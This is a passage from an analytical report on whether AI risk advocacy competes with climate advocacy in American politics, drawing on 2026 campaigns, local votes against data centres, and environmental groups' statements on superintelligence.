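By 2026 American Democrats were saying so little about climate change that some researchers had begun to call this "climate hushing". In an Associated Press article that August, Riccardi and colleagues reported that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had talked constantly in his campaign six years earlier about the Green New Deal, a plan he had sponsored to remake the economy around clean energy. In 2026 he still mentioned it, but mostly used other issues to show that he was left-wing and ready to fight Trump. Tatishe Nteta, a political scientist, said that a candidate's view on Israel now determined whether they counted as a progressive.

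This is close to the evidence required in the last row of the table. The same politician ran twice, and observers could identify what had replaced climate change in his campaign, which was not AI.

Some of the silence was deliberate. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, published advice titled "The First Rule About Solving Climate Change: Don't Say Climate Change". The institute argued that voters found the issue intimidating and complex, so Democrats should win elections on other subjects and deal with the climate once in power. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island told Riccardi and colleagues that ignoring climate change was a strategic "blunder". He thought it had become an economic issue because it was damaging people's home insurance and property values. If Whitehouse is right, Democrats can talk about the climate and living costs together, and the party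 is partly responsible for the competition between the two issues.

The Sunrise Movement offers a test of whether AI risk draws people away from climate advocacy. Young climate activists founded it in 2017, and they are the kind of people an AI safety campaign might hope to recruit. When the group widened its mission in October 2025, it chose to fight what it calls "fascism" rather than work on AI. Its director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, did not think people cared less about the climate, but said they were "increasingly freaked out about other issues". Polling is consistent with this, as the share of Democrats who call climate change a very big problem has hardly changed since 2016.

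Riccardi and colleagues report that climate change was eclipsed by affordability, Israel and, above all, how to confront Trump. AI appears in their account only through the backlash against data centres, in which climate is one of several complaints. McKenzie Wilson of Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, said that when voters are this angry about the economy, "it's hard to think about long-term, existential problems". That would apply to extinction from AI as much as to global warming, so on this account economic worries are displacing both.

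AI could have delayed little climate legislation in Congress in 2025 or 2026, because no major bill to cut emissions could become law with Trump in the White House. A conflict is more likely if Democrats regain both Congress and the presidency, because a new government has only a few months to pass large bills. Climate advocates who followed Searchlight's advice would then expect climate legislation in return, and AI safety advocates would want their own bill passed in the same months. The House Energy and Commerce Committee deals with both energy and technology, so some of the same members and staff would have to handle both bills.

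### A shared opponent

The two causes have a common opponent in Trump. During New York's Climate Week in September 2026, *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (Gearino, 2026) reported that the president had dismissed concerns about both global warming and AI as a "hoax". People who have spent years answering that charge about the climate may sympathise with scientists who now hear it about AI. But AI safety groups that still hope to persuade Republicans may prefer to keep their distance from climate campaigners.

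Both subjects also came up at the UN General Assembly that month. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls to rein in the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Inside Climate News reported a clash over climate policy there. Leaders' annual speeches to the assembly could be a good test of crowding out. Each country gets one short slot, and the UN keeps the texts, so researchers could check whether leaders who added a passage on AI shortened their passage on climate more than other leaders did.

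### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026 voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, and citizens rather than elected officials had started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

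These votes are the best available evidence on whether concern about AI and concern about the climate can reinforce each other in politics. Data centres matter to both causes because they use large amounts of electricity and supply the computing power for advanced AI. A joint campaign by climate groups and AI safety groups would have been a clear case of the two concerns reinforcing each other.

The campaigners against data centres came from local and environmental groups, not AI safety organisations. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls Ohio the epicentre of the movement. A bipartisan grassroots group there, Conserve Ohio, helped ten cities and villages to amend their charters. All ten amendments passed, several with around 70% of the vote or more, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Capital B traces the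 wider opposition to Black environmental groups in Memphis, Tennessee, which had fought air pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. These groups have much in common with climate campaigners, but their main demand is a say over who has to live beside polluting industry.

Electricity bills seem to have mattered more to voters than either cause. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". Fox Business' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) lists voters' concerns as energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after linking data centres to the cost of living. In Texas, where Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat, their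 Senate candidate campaigned against a data-centre tax break worth a projected $3.3 billion.

The size of the majorities also counts against climate concern as the main cause. Suppose that Republicans and Democrats each cast half the votes and that every Democrat opposed data centres. If *R* is the share of Republicans who opposed them, then

*0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × R = 77%*

which makes *R* 54%. The true split between the parties varied from town to town, but *R* would be higher still if some Democrats supported the projects. As Gallup's figures showed, hardly any Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, and even the 27% who worry that much about data centres' environmental impact would account for only half of the Republican opposition. Fear of AI may have added some votes, but no one appears to have asked these voters about extinction.

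The climate might benefit anyway. In Georgia, where electricity bills had become contentious, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, which they had last held in 1996, according to Ruddock. Such commissions influence whether utilities build gas plants or solar farms, so voters angry about their bills may have helped elect commissioners who will cut emissions. The local bans are less certain to help. If a developer turned away by one Ohio village builds the same data centre in the next county, neither emissions nor the pace of AI development will change much.

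The industry's political spending gives both sides another common opponent. Ruddock describes a network linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network spent millions of dollars on the elections and achieved little. Groups that lose to the same donors often start to cooperate, but in November the local campaigns were winning without outside help, so they had less need for allies.

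### What AI politics is about

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes prominent, politicians attach it to the case they were already making. How that issue fares then depends on how strongly voters feel about the older grievance, so AI policy ends up following inflation more than research on AI. This is one reason why bills might matter more than extinction. November's votes, which came after Leicht and others had debated a national moratorium on data centres, fit this argument well.

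Leicht's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known left-wing politicians in Congress. He suggests that they took up AI safety because it suited their argument that unrestrained corporations threaten humanity. They had previously made that argument about climate change and workers' rights, so AI may replace climate change as their leading example. But they could also use both, since a politician who blames corporations for one danger can easily bring up the other. Counting how often Sanders mentioned each subject before and after he took up AI would help show which has happened.

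If Leicht is right, AI catastrophe itself will use up less political capital than its prominence suggests, because politicians will spend much of their effort on prices, jobs and dislike of large companies. He favours quiet compromise on AI safety and thinks popular campaigns produce bad policy, so he is not a neutral observer. One of Sanders's proposals also does not fit the theory, because it addresses the danger of machines too powerful to control rather than the price of electricity. With Representative Greg Casar, he has promoted a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

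Leicht also identifies an obstacle to any alliance between the two causes. Many people who dislike AI think it is a scam, and the complaint that technology companies are "boiling the oceans for nothing" appeals to them more than the idea that AI is dangerously powerful. In 2023, for example, Crane worried about AI's energy use but called the idea of self-aware machines "downright silly". Climate campaigners who share that view would find it awkward to ally with people who expect AI to surpass humanity, even when both want fewer data centres.

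### Environmental groups that have taken up AI risk

At least one environmental organisation has overcome that obstacle. Food & Water Watch, an American group that campaigns against fossil fuels and for clean water, asked its supporters to write to Congress in favour of the Sanders and Casar bill. Its appeal, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites AI scientists who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. Besides the ban and the pause, the bill would set up a cabinet-level agency to monitor AI systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities. The letter the group drafted for supporters mentions "dirty AI data centers" once but doesn't mention climate change.

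In November the group followed this with *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Food & Water Watch, 2026), an article by two of its staff. This is the clearest sign so far that the environmental movement is spending some of its time on AI risk, but it doesn't show that climate work lost that time. The group filed the article under data centres, which it was already fighting, and it still campaigns on climate and energy. If the same staff would otherwise have written about data centres' water use, climate work lost nothing. The appeal may also have attracted supporters who will later sign a petition against a gas pipeline. Only the group's budgets and staffing could show which of these happened.

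Other environmental groups have stayed closer to their usual subjects. In *Tell Congress*, Greenpeace USA asks supporters to back a national moratorium on AI data centres, which a climate group could want even if it thought AI could never cause human extinction.

The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes unlimited economic growth on environmental grounds, addresses both AI catastrophe and climate change in one proposed law, the Limits to AI Act. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents AI's existential threat as a "looming risk" alongside existing harms, such as data centres' use of energy and water. The largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Some now draw up to 2 gigawatts, and the chipmaker Nvidia has announced plans for one of about 10. If the bill capped that growth, advocates of both causes could use their political capital to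 support it together.

The climate movement has not been central to most of the broader alliances on AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, brought AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI together with trade unions, teachers, actors and Christian organisations. Two signatories also work on climate change. They are Eko, which campaigns against corporate abuses, and the B Team, a group of business leaders. Signing a declaration takes very little time away from an organisation's climate work.

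Nobody appears to have counted how many campaigners have left climate work for AI risk. Such moves could matter more than petitions, because an experienced organiser is hard to replace. To measure the effect, researchers would also need to count people who moved in the other direction, and ask those who left climate work what they would have done otherwise. If an activist had already given up on climate politics after Trump's return, for example, concern about AI did not cause the climate movement to lose them.
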